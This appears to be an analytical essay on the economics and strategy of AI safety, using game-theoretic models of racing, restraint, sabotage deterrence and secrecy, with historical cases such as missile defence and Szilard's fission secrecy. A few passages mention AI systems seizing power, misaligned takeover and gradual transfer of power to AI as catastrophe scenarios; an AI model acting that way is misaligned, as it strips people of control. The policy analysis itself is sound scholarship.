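Alignment research also serves developers' commercial interests. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which users quickly taught to produce racial slurs. Later developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This training made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded AI race. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies have good reasons to pay for it themselves.

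Markets supply safety well when failures hurt customers quickly and customers can see the cause. Nielsen gives the example of airlines, where deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many harms from ASI to be of these kinds. Defending society against them would take public institutions and a great deal of money. For comparison, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014.

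*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) distinguishes the two kinds of safety by modeling the safety tax, which is the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. For a given amount of safety spending, a 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about *θ*%. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance turns odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1. If *θ* is zero or negative, there is little or no tax. This may be the case for self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. Companies will pay for that kind of safety without encouragement, but they are likely to neglect safety that carries a high tax and mostly protects other people.

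There is some evidence that AI companies neglect safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question's examples included frequent but less serious harms, such as biased decisions, about as many wanted an increase, but fewer answered "much more". The paper infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This evidence is weak because it relies on a difference in how strongly experts answered two wordings of an opinion question.

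The market argument alone does not establish Nielsen's conclusion that alignment work has probably raised the risk of extinction. If other researchers would soon have found an equally good way to make chatbots polite, the original work brought the race forward by only that short time. The conclusion also depends on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. Nielsen accepts that alignment research reduces that danger, so someone who thinks it is the largest danger could accept the whole market argument and still want more alignment research.

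*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because they give users finer control, but it treats the overall effect as an empirical question. It recommends looking for techniques that would prevent AI systems from seizing power but wouldn't give users that control.

Nielsen's argument is more persuasive as support for Guest and colleagues' advice that public funders should favour alignment research that mainly reduces risk.

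### When a later failure is worse

A safety measure might do harm even if no company takes more risk in response. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

Their argument about AI has the same structure. A serious safety failure will happen at some point, and the more powerful AI is when it first happens, the worse the result will be. Safety measures postpone the first failure, and AI grows more powerful in the meantime. If people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not adopt the measures.

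The effect could be strong. Suppose a failure in the first year would cause 1 unit of damage, and that this damage grows by 50% a year as AI becomes more powerful. If the chance of failure is 50% each year, the first failure comes after two years and causes 2 units of damage on average. A safety measure that lowers the annual chance to 40% delays the first failure by only six months on average, but doubles its expected damage to 4 units.

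This calculation assumes that the annual chance of failure never falls further. If it started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of ever having a failure would be only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like that. People have to design and operate the safeguards, and they make mistakes. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, which isn't needed to cause damage. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety, and a later lapse would do more harm.

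These are reasons to doubt that safety will become perfect, but they do not show that failure is certain. The argument also depends on the potential damage continuing to grow as AI becomes more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if there is a maximum amount of damage, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. After that point, delay no longer makes the first failure worse, and it gives people more years to prevent it.

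Minimising the damage from the first failure may also be the wrong goal. In another of their examples, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but is plainly right. Cappelen and colleagues agree that judging such cases requires weighing all the consequences. They reply that saving the village might be a mistake if its destruction would have led the town to protect itself. Similarly, they argue, AI that seems safe might attract more funding and bring the disaster sooner.

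They present the whole argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion. They do not object to ordinary measures that limit damage. The argument is strongest against a measure that postpones failures while AI grows more powerful, without making the eventual failure less harmful.

### Making the gain last

Developers suffer from disasters too, which gives them a reason to keep some of the safety they gain. In the game with two firms, suppose that winning is worth 1 and each firm loses *D* in a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 1/(3 + 2*D*), which is 20% if *D* is 1 and about 4% if *D* is 10. But this chance doesn't depend on *c*, so firms still use all of a small safety improvement to increase performance. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety improvements can backfire even when a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it.

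Large losses can therefore make a race much safer without stopping developers from taking more risks when methods become safer. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so its loss may be tiny compared with the harm to everyone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would demand minimum safety measures from the firms they cover.

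Regulation can preserve the safety gain more directly, depending on what it limits. If a regulator caps performance at 1 in the game, a breakthrough that halves the danger of each unit cuts the chance of disaster from 33% to 17%, and the cap keeps it there. If the regulator instead caps the chance of disaster at 20%, the race is safer than it would be without the rule, but firms respond to the breakthrough by raising performance from 0.6 to 1.2, so the chance of disaster stays at 20%.

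*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours something close to a cap on risk, under which developers would hold back whenever their systems are about to become more capable than existing safety methods can handle. Safety research would then let development continue without becoming more dangerous. Holding back would also give researchers more time to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it.

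Requiring developers to do more safety work is less effective if they can still choose how fast to develop. In Gan's model, when every laboratory's safety work rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the laboratories increase capability research from 50% to 75%, which uses all the computing power they have left. The risk falls from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also sets the share for capability research, the risk falls to 4%.

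Raising the price of computing power slows everyone down, but it also makes safety work more expensive. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, if safety and performance respond equally to spending, a higher price makes identical competitors safer only when *θ* is above 1. When *θ* is below 1, the lower performance doesn't make up for their cuts to safety, and a disaster becomes more likely.

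## How a solution can end restraint or provoke rivals

In risk compensation, competitors who are already racing use a safer method to race harder. But some technologies are dangerous enough that rivals would rather not race at all. A safer method can end that restraint, or frighten one rival into attacking the other's project. A destabilising solution is a safety solution that gives some actor a new reason to race, strike first or drop restraint.

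### A game of restraint

Suppose two states could each build a powerful technology. If both hold back, each gets 60. If either races, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, unless the winner's system causes a catastrophe, in which case each gets −200. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and a state that races alone always wins.

If the risk of catastrophe is 30%, a state that races alone expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. The state that holds back gets nothing if the system works and suffers equally if it doesn't, so it expects −0.3 × 200 = −60. If both race, each has an even chance of ending up in either position, so each expects (10 − 60)/2 = −25.

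At a 5% risk, the lone racer expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85, and the state that held back expects −10. If both race, each expects (85 − 10)/2 = 37.5.

| What the states do | This state's payoff at 30% risk | This state's payoff at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Only this state races | 10 | 85 |
| Only the rival races | −60 | −10 |
| Both race | −25 | 37.5 |

When the risk is 30%, a state that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back, because its payoff is 60 if it does and 10 if it races. A state that expects its rival to race will race too, because its payoff is −25 if it does and −60 if it holds back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning neither state gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

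When the risk is 5%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 85 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 37.5 rather than −10 if the rival races. Whether the method does harm depends on what the states were doing before it arrived. If both were holding back, they now race, so the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 5% and each state's payoff falls from 60 to 37.5. If both were already racing, the method cuts the risk from 30% to 5% and raises each state's payoff from −25 to 37.5.

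### When only one state has the method

Now suppose that only one state has the safer method. Its own system carries a 5% risk and its rival's still carries 30%.

The holder will race no matter what its rival does. The rival would hold back if the holder did, but it can see that the holder won't, so it races too. Each side wins half the time, so the overall risk is (5% + 30%)/2 = 17.5%. The holder expects (85 − 60)/2 = 12.5, and its rival expects (10 − 10)/2 = 0.

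Both states had 60 before the discovery, so even the discoverer is 47.5 worse off. Each state would still rather make the discovery than leave it to the other, because the discoverer ends up with 12.5 and the other state with 0.

The holder can do better by giving the method away, because the rival will win half the time and its accidents hurt the holder too. Sharing cuts the rival's risk by 25 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 × 200 = 50 to the holder when the rival wins, or 25 on average. This raises the holder's payoff from 12.5 to 37.5.

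This assumes that having the method alone doesn't help the holder win. If it raises the holder's chance of winning to *q*, the holder expects 85*q* − 60(1 − *q*) from keeping it secret, which is more than the 37.5 from sharing when *q* is above about 67%. At 80%, the holder gets 56 by keeping the secret, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% instead of 5%. Sharing would gain the rival 43.5 and lose the holder only 18.5, so a payment from the rival could leave both better off if they trusted each other enough to arrange one.

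### Changing the numbers

Restraint lasts if racing alone pays no more than holding back together. With *W* for the value of winning, *K* for the loss in a catastrophe and *R* for the value of mutual restraint, the risk *p* must satisfy

*p* ≥ (*W* − *R*) / (*W* + *K*).

| Assumption changed | Lowest risk at which restraint is stable |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Catastrophe costs 100 instead of 200 | 20% |
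| Catastrophe costs 1,000 | 3.6% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 80 instead of 60 | 6.7% |
| Winning is worth 70 instead of 100 | 3.7% |

States still show restraint when the risk falls to 5% if they would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe or gain only 70 by winning. A safer method therefore doesn't have to end restraint among states that would lose enough in a catastrophe or gain little by winning.

The size of the improvement matters too. A method that cuts the risk from 30% to 15% does no harm, because a lone racer would get only 55, less than under restraint. One that cuts it to 10% sets off a race with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Later improvements make that race safer, but even a perfect method leaves each state with an expected 50, less than it had under restraint. This last result depends on each state valuing restraint more than an even chance of winning. It also leaves out people outside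 the two states, who might benefit a great deal from a safe version of the technology.

Another assumption is that a lone racer is no more careful than two competing ones. Suppose a lone racer could take its time and reduce the risk to 10%, while a contested race still carried a 30% risk. A state racing alone would then gain 70, and a state that held back while the other raced would lose 20, less than the 25 each would lose by racing together. Each state would want to be the only racer, so restraint would be unstable even before anyone found a safer method.

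*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a pause in the development of artificial superintelligence. In its model, two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing to make their systems completely safe. Even with a pause, one state eventually develops superintelligence. Racing gives a state a speed advantage, which grows as it gives up more safety.

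In one case of the model, two equally capable states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible (*σ* is 0.1). A mutual pause is stable if the loss from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. A state will pause even while its rival races if the loss is at least 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, what each state does depends on what it expects the other to do.

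We can use formulas from Roussel and colleagues to work out what a safety breakthrough would do, although the researchers do not consider this question. Suppose a breakthrough lowers the risk of racing from 15% to 5%.

| | Cost at which a mutual pause is stable | Cost at which a state pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Original race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Safer race, smaller speed advantage | 2.9 | 5.2 |
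| Safer race, same speed advantage | 6.8 | 32.1 |

If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, as in the game above, the breakthrough ends the pause in both versions. If it is six times as bad, the breakthrough strengthens restraint when safer racing also means a smaller speed advantage, because both states then pause without needing to trust each other. But if racers keep their full advantage, both states race. A safety method that lets developers go just as fast is therefore more likely to be destabilising than one that works by slowing them down.

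Roussel and colleagues base their 15% assumption on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They also assume that each state chooses only once. If states can watch each other and respond, the threat of a race may sustain restraint for longer. But Fudenberg and Koh found that even firms that watch each other cannot keep to a safe pace once the danger falls below a cutoff.

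### Missile defence

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem with missile defence. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Kosygin found this hard to accept because the defences were meant to save lives. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defended areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area per country.

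An example shows why rival countries might limit their defences. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's. The threat of retaliation with the remaining 200 is enough to deter an attack. If each country then builds a defence that stops 200 warheads, the attacker can expect to escape unharmed, while the defence of a country that waits to be attacked would be far too small, so each has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

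Even if nobody attacks, each country has a reason to build another 200 warheads to restore its deterrent. The treaty's preamble accordingly says that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative, that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. He acknowledged in the same speech that other countries might see defences combined with offensive weapons as aggressive. To address this concern, he offered to share the technology. When he repeated the offer at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said he couldn't take it seriously because the United States would not even share its dairy equipment.

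Gorbachev doubted that Reagan's successors would hand over such an advantage. In the restraint game, the side that holds the method gains by sharing it when each side has an even chance of winning, so its rival can believe an offer to share. When the method raises the holder's chance of winning above 67%, the rival needs it more but has less reason to believe the offer.

Sharing the defence might not have helped even if Gorbachev had believed the offer. In the example, both countries already have the same defence, which is why both might strike first. Sharing removes the danger only if the defence can stop a full attack of 1,000 warheads, and the two countries would have to pass through the dangerous stage before reaching that point. The United States had not built a defence that could stop a full Soviet or Russian attack when it withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

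The United States did share information about another nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union: permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These locks reduce accidents without making a deliberate attack more attractive, so the United States lost little by sharing the information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a precedent for sharing solutions to AI alignment. It is a good precedent for methods that only prevent accidents, but a weaker one for methods that also make it worthwhile to build a more powerful system.

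### Would solving alignment remove a reason for caution?

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the benefit of reaching AGI first depends on solving alignment. Developers who expect to lose control of what they build have little to gain by building it first, so their situation moves from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. The post recommends showing them evidence that powerful models fail in ways nobody intended. The same reasoning implies that convincing evidence that alignment had been solved would move them back towards a prisoner's dilemma.

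*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example that shows how a safety advance could end a single government's restraint. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead if it holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the system, because 10% is less than 20%. It would have held back if its chance of losing control had been 30%, so alignment research that cut the risk from 30% to 10% would lead it to go ahead.

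This argument assumes that governments are holding back because they fear an accident, which is doubtful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also see no clear evidence that China is racing for superintelligence, but they suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. Policymakers who don't believe in superintelligence don't fear losing control of it, so a solution would have no such fear to remove.

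Fear of losing control could still lead governments to hold back later. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control has been rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These show that more people are worried, but not that any government has given up a system it could have built. If worry does lead governments to hold back, a solution to alignment could remove more restraint than it could today.

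### Pre-emption and sabotage

A solution might also lead a rival to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's superintelligence project threatens other states' survival whether or not the state keeps control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it might let the state dominate the rest. They expect rivals to threaten to sabotage such projects, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to bombing data centres. They treat the ABM Treaty as a model for the restraint they want, because under it each superpower agreed to stay vulnerable.

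If rivals are in danger whether or not alignment is solved, it is not obvious why solving it would make an attack more likely. In a modified version of the restraint game, losing means domination and is worth −100 instead of 0. A state can also stop its rival's project by attacking it, but the conflict leaves the attacker with a payoff of −50.

If the rival finishes alone with a 30% risk of catastrophe, the other state expects 0.7 × (−100) − 0.3 × 200 = −130. If the risk is 5%, it expects −105. The state therefore fears the safer system less, unless it considers domination worse than catastrophe. But it also gets 60 if both hold back, so its decision depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to go ahead. It will attack if it puts that chance above 58% when the risk is 30%, or above 67% when the risk is 5%.

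The solution therefore makes the state slightly more patient, but it may greatly increase the chance that the rival goes ahead. A state that put this chance at 20% before the solution and 90% afterwards would attack only afterwards, mainly because the solution had made the rival willing to finish.

Secrecy does not reliably keep a project from provoking its rivals. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. If rivals can steal its research, they can keep up, and the project gains little. If they can't, they may conclude that force is their only option. Katzke and Futerman think the project could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close it was, or thought they might win the race themselves.

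Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would start a preventive war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and they find it hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless computing. They still think one side could attack if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

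The threat of sabotage could also replace the fear of accidents as a reason for restraint. At a 5% risk, a lone racer in the original game expects 85, compared with 60 for holding back. If successful sabotage would leave it with nothing, a 30% chance of that is enough to make racing worse than holding back, because 0.7 × 85 = 59.5.

But sabotage may hurt the racer much less than that. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues object that a state that stops its project voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the game, sabotage would then only return the racer to 60, so the racer would have nothing to lose by trying, however often sabotage works.

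Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because the state must spend heavily to protect its project, which reveals its intentions. Their argument holds in the game if protection is expensive enough. If sabotage works half the time and returns the racer to 60, racing is worth 72.5 before the cost of protection, so precautions costing more than 12.5 would make racing a bad choice.

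Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about how much warning rivals would have. David Abecassis argues that once AI systems are doing all the research on their successors, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence might buy time but doubts it would last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers manage without enormous data centres. It adds that if projects become well protected against hackers and spies, missiles may be the only threat left.

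### What the critics of racing say

Critics of racing doubt that solving alignment would make racing sensible, even for a purely self-interested state. *Against racing to AGI* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and being the only one to hold back 0. It lowers the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the leader may not gain a decisive advantage if rivals can steal its models, sabotage its work or stay close behind.

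The paper says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with these last figures. But a state that trusts its rival completely to hold back is indifferent between racing and holding back, and a state with any doubt does better by racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The paper's case therefore rests more on its other argument, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. The restraint game supports the point about a decisive advantage more strongly, because restraint continues even with the safer method if winning is worth 70 instead of 100.

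*Against racing to AGI* also lists five kinds of catastrophe and argues that technical alignment directly prevents only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse of an aligned system, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. If these four add an independent 10% risk of catastrophe to any race, the total risk after the solution is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%. A lone racer then expects 0.855 × 100 − 0.145 × 200 = 56.5, so mutual restraint is still stable.

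This works only for dangers that the racer would suffer and takes seriously. A war would harm both sides, but misuse by the winner might harm only the loser, so the prospect of it would not deter the winner. Katzke and Futerman argue that a successful project could also destroy democracy in the country that built it, because a few people would control a system more powerful than the rest of the state. That should worry most citizens, but perhaps not those who expect to be in control.

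### The cost of leaving the problem unsolved

None of this makes it wise to leave alignment unsolved, because restraint may fail anyway. At a 30% risk, the restraint game has two stable outcomes, and two states that mistrust each other may end up in the bad one.

Let *f* be the chance that restraint fails if nobody finds the safer method. The chance of catastrophe is then 30% × *f*, compared with 5% if both states have the method and race. The solution lowers the total risk whenever *f* is above one in six. The states themselves gain only when *f* is above about 26%, because they also lose the benefits of restraint. Their expected payoff is 60 − 85*f* without the method and 37.5 if both have it and race.

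These thresholds are easy to reach if restraint has to last. If restraint has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 19% chance of failing within four years and a 26.5% chance within six. There may also be more than two actors. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone, and an actor who never feared an accident will not wait for a solution.

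The case for finding the method is weaker if only one state has it. The race then carries a 17.5% risk of catastrophe, so finding the method makes catastrophe less likely only if restraint had more than a 58% chance of failing. If the holder shares the method, that threshold falls to 17%.

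## What secrecy gains its holder and costs everyone else

In the worked example with two developers, the discoverer gains 45 by keeping its safer method secret, while the rival loses 60 and the public loses 25.

The discoverer in that example wants to keep an advantage. People also keep secrets to avoid blame for something that went wrong, or to stop others from using the knowledge to do harm. Only the last of these motives directly protects the public, so someone with either of the others has a reason to claim it.

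Suppose publishing the method would also help someone harm the public, and the expected harm is *M*. Secrecy is then better for society only if *M* is more than 40, the amount by which publication would otherwise raise the total. But the discoverer gains 45 from secrecy whatever *M* is, as long as the harm falls on other people. It would keep the method secret whether *M* were zero or 100, and could claim that danger was the reason in either case, so outsiders can't infer from its secrecy how dangerous the method is.

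A firm that keeps information secret to avoid blame can claim to be preventing misuse. For example, a firm whose software has caused an accident may know of a flaw that attackers could use. It has a good reason to say nothing in public until its customers have installed a fix. If it fears lawsuits, it also has a reason to stay quiet afterwards, and it can still give the risk of attack as its explanation.

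One way to tell the motives apart is to look at whom the holder refuses to tell.

| Motive | Whom the holder wants to keep uninformed | Whom it could still tell |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage | Rivals | Regulators and outside testers who promise confidentiality |
| Avoiding blame | Victims, courts, regulators and customers | Rivals, if it can stay anonymous |
| Preventing misuse | People who might do harm | Anyone who can repair the flaw or use the method safely, including rivals |

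A firm that cites misuse as its reason for secrecy but won't tell even the owner of a vulnerable system is probably protecting something else. Refusing to tell rivals is weaker evidence of this, because every extra person who knows a secret may leak it. A developer that sincerely fears misuse might therefore make the same choice as one that is protecting its market.

### What outsiders lose

The example counts only the benefit lost when the rival never adopts the method, but the rival may also spend money looking for it. If a method costs 50 to find and five developers each find it separately, they spend 250 in total, when one could have found it for 50 and shared it for almost nothing. Some repetition is worthwhile because a second team may catch the first team's mistake, but only if the teams compare results.

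Mistakes also last longer when fewer people can look for them. Suppose a safety test has a defect that each reader has a 10% chance of noticing. Five colleagues have a 41% chance of finding it, while fifty readers have a more than 99% chance. These figures assume that readers notice things independently, but colleagues who designed the test together probably share blind spots, so their real chance is lower.

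Outside researchers also fall behind. If a company uses an AI model internally for six months before releasing it, and an outside study takes another six, the results describe a system that is a year old. The company may have replaced it by then, and the researchers cannot tell whether their findings apply to the new one.

### Szilard and the fission results

The physicist Leo Szilard had a stronger case for secrecy than most. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered that uranium atoms can split, he realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction if each split released enough neutrons to cause more. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested that physicists hold back such results because they might lead to bombs.

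Szilard had little advantage to protect, because there was no American bomb project yet. But his plan needed every capable laboratory to take part. He and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University asked a journal to delay their papers on neutrons from uranium. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, and in April it reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, an overestimate that still suggested a chain reaction was possible. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about uranium's potential. Since the findings were no longer secret, the Columbia group let its own papers appear.

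Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that it absorbed few enough to be a promising moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi objected, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. This time it was enough for one laboratory to withhold its result, because nobody else had yet published a good measurement.

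In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen also measured graphite's neutron absorption, and in early 1941 they reported roughly twice the true figure. The usual explanation is that their sample was impure. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a trace of it can ruin graphite for a reactor, and Szilard had pressed American manufacturers to remove it. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mostly from one plant in Norway. Fermi's team used graphite in the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in December 1942.

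In the usual account, publishing the Columbia figure would have shown Bothe his mistake and given Germany a much easier route to a reactor. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in 2000 that Bothe's result played a large part in the German failure. The historian Mark Walker disputes how far the Germans were misled. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle told German Army Ordnance that impurities were the problem and that purer carbon could work. According to Walker, officials decided that making graphite pure enough would cost too much when they could get heavy water from Norway.

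If Walker is right, the American figure would have confirmed what the army already knew. It might still have changed the decision, since a firm measurement from Fermi would have been more convincing than Hanle's warning. But a graphite reactor alone would not have given Germany a bomb. Early in 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. So Szilard's secrecy may have denied Germany a cheaper reactor, but it probably did not prevent a German bomb.

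Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### Wartime patents

Szilard asked for voluntary silence, but from July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied what happened to the inventions under these orders. An applicant who received a secrecy order could not disclose the invention, get a patent on it or appeal. From 1941, anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, covering technologies including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

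Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret patents with public ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the date when secrecy ended. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. For each year, Gross compared secret patents with others of the same age and technical class, then examined how the difference changed between early and late filings. Gross left out nuclear patents from the Manhattan Project because they stayed secret after 1945.

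How often later patents cite an invention is a rough measure of how much others built on it. Among firms without a wartime research contract, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, relative to similar public patents. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern, so secrecy itself probably caused the difference. The gap came mostly from citations in patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced the country's follow-on invention for a few years without causing the original ideas to be lost permanently.

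Gross found no such effect among firms with research contracts. These firms could ask for permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers. That may be why their inventions did not suffer, although the government was also a ready customer for their work.

Firms also changed their research. The larger the share of a firm's applications in a field that the patent office made secret, the more likely the firm was to stop patenting in that field. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from small firms and firms without contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts that this is the main explanation, because large firms could switch to trade secrets more easily, yet they reacted less.

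The chemical company Du Pont's catalogues provide limited evidence of how secrecy affected products. Gross searched them for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a given catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

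Secrecy did keep the inventions out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. This evidence can't show what German or Japanese spies learned, or whether the secrets would have helped them. The study therefore quantifies some of the harm from secrecy but not the military benefit.

A firm that chooses secrecy can still sell its product, but many firms under compulsory secrecy could not, so their losses are a poor guide to how much a firm loses by choosing secrecy. The loss of follow-on invention is more relevant, because other inventors lack the same information whether a firm or a government withholds it. Gross also notes that compulsory secrecy may benefit some established firms by holding back competitors. A company that asks the government to keep a technology secret for national security may want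 that advantage.

### Publication at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the best-known recent case of an AI developer becoming more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's account came from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described the changes as a way to protect the company's lead.

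*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a report that it became harder at DeepMind to publish work that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. The company keeps an advantage by withholding such techniques. Withholding weaknesses could be a way to avoid blame, though it is also reasonable to wait if attackers could exploit them. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research elsewhere.

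A six-month embargo on a safety method that would prevent ten serious accidents a year would allow five of them. An embargo on a technique that only makes a model more powerful would inconvenience other people somewhat, and in a race it might make them safer. A single rule for sensitive papers could easily cover both kinds of research.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the new rules would slow progress. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, so readily. AlphaFold is an imperfect example, because the embargo reportedly applied to generative AI, where DeepMind has direct competitors. Her objection applies better to the review process, which could discourage publication of all kinds.

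The rules may also have made it harder for DeepMind to attract and keep staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two, according to figures Nolan cites from the data company Zeki. Zeki's researchers say the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions, which fits Bostrom's view that good researchers like to work where they can publish.

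It is hard to say how much of the decline the rules explain. Current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Sixty percent of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. These competitors also keep secrets, so most of the people who left probably weren't looking mainly for freedom to publish.

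### How open developers are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release.

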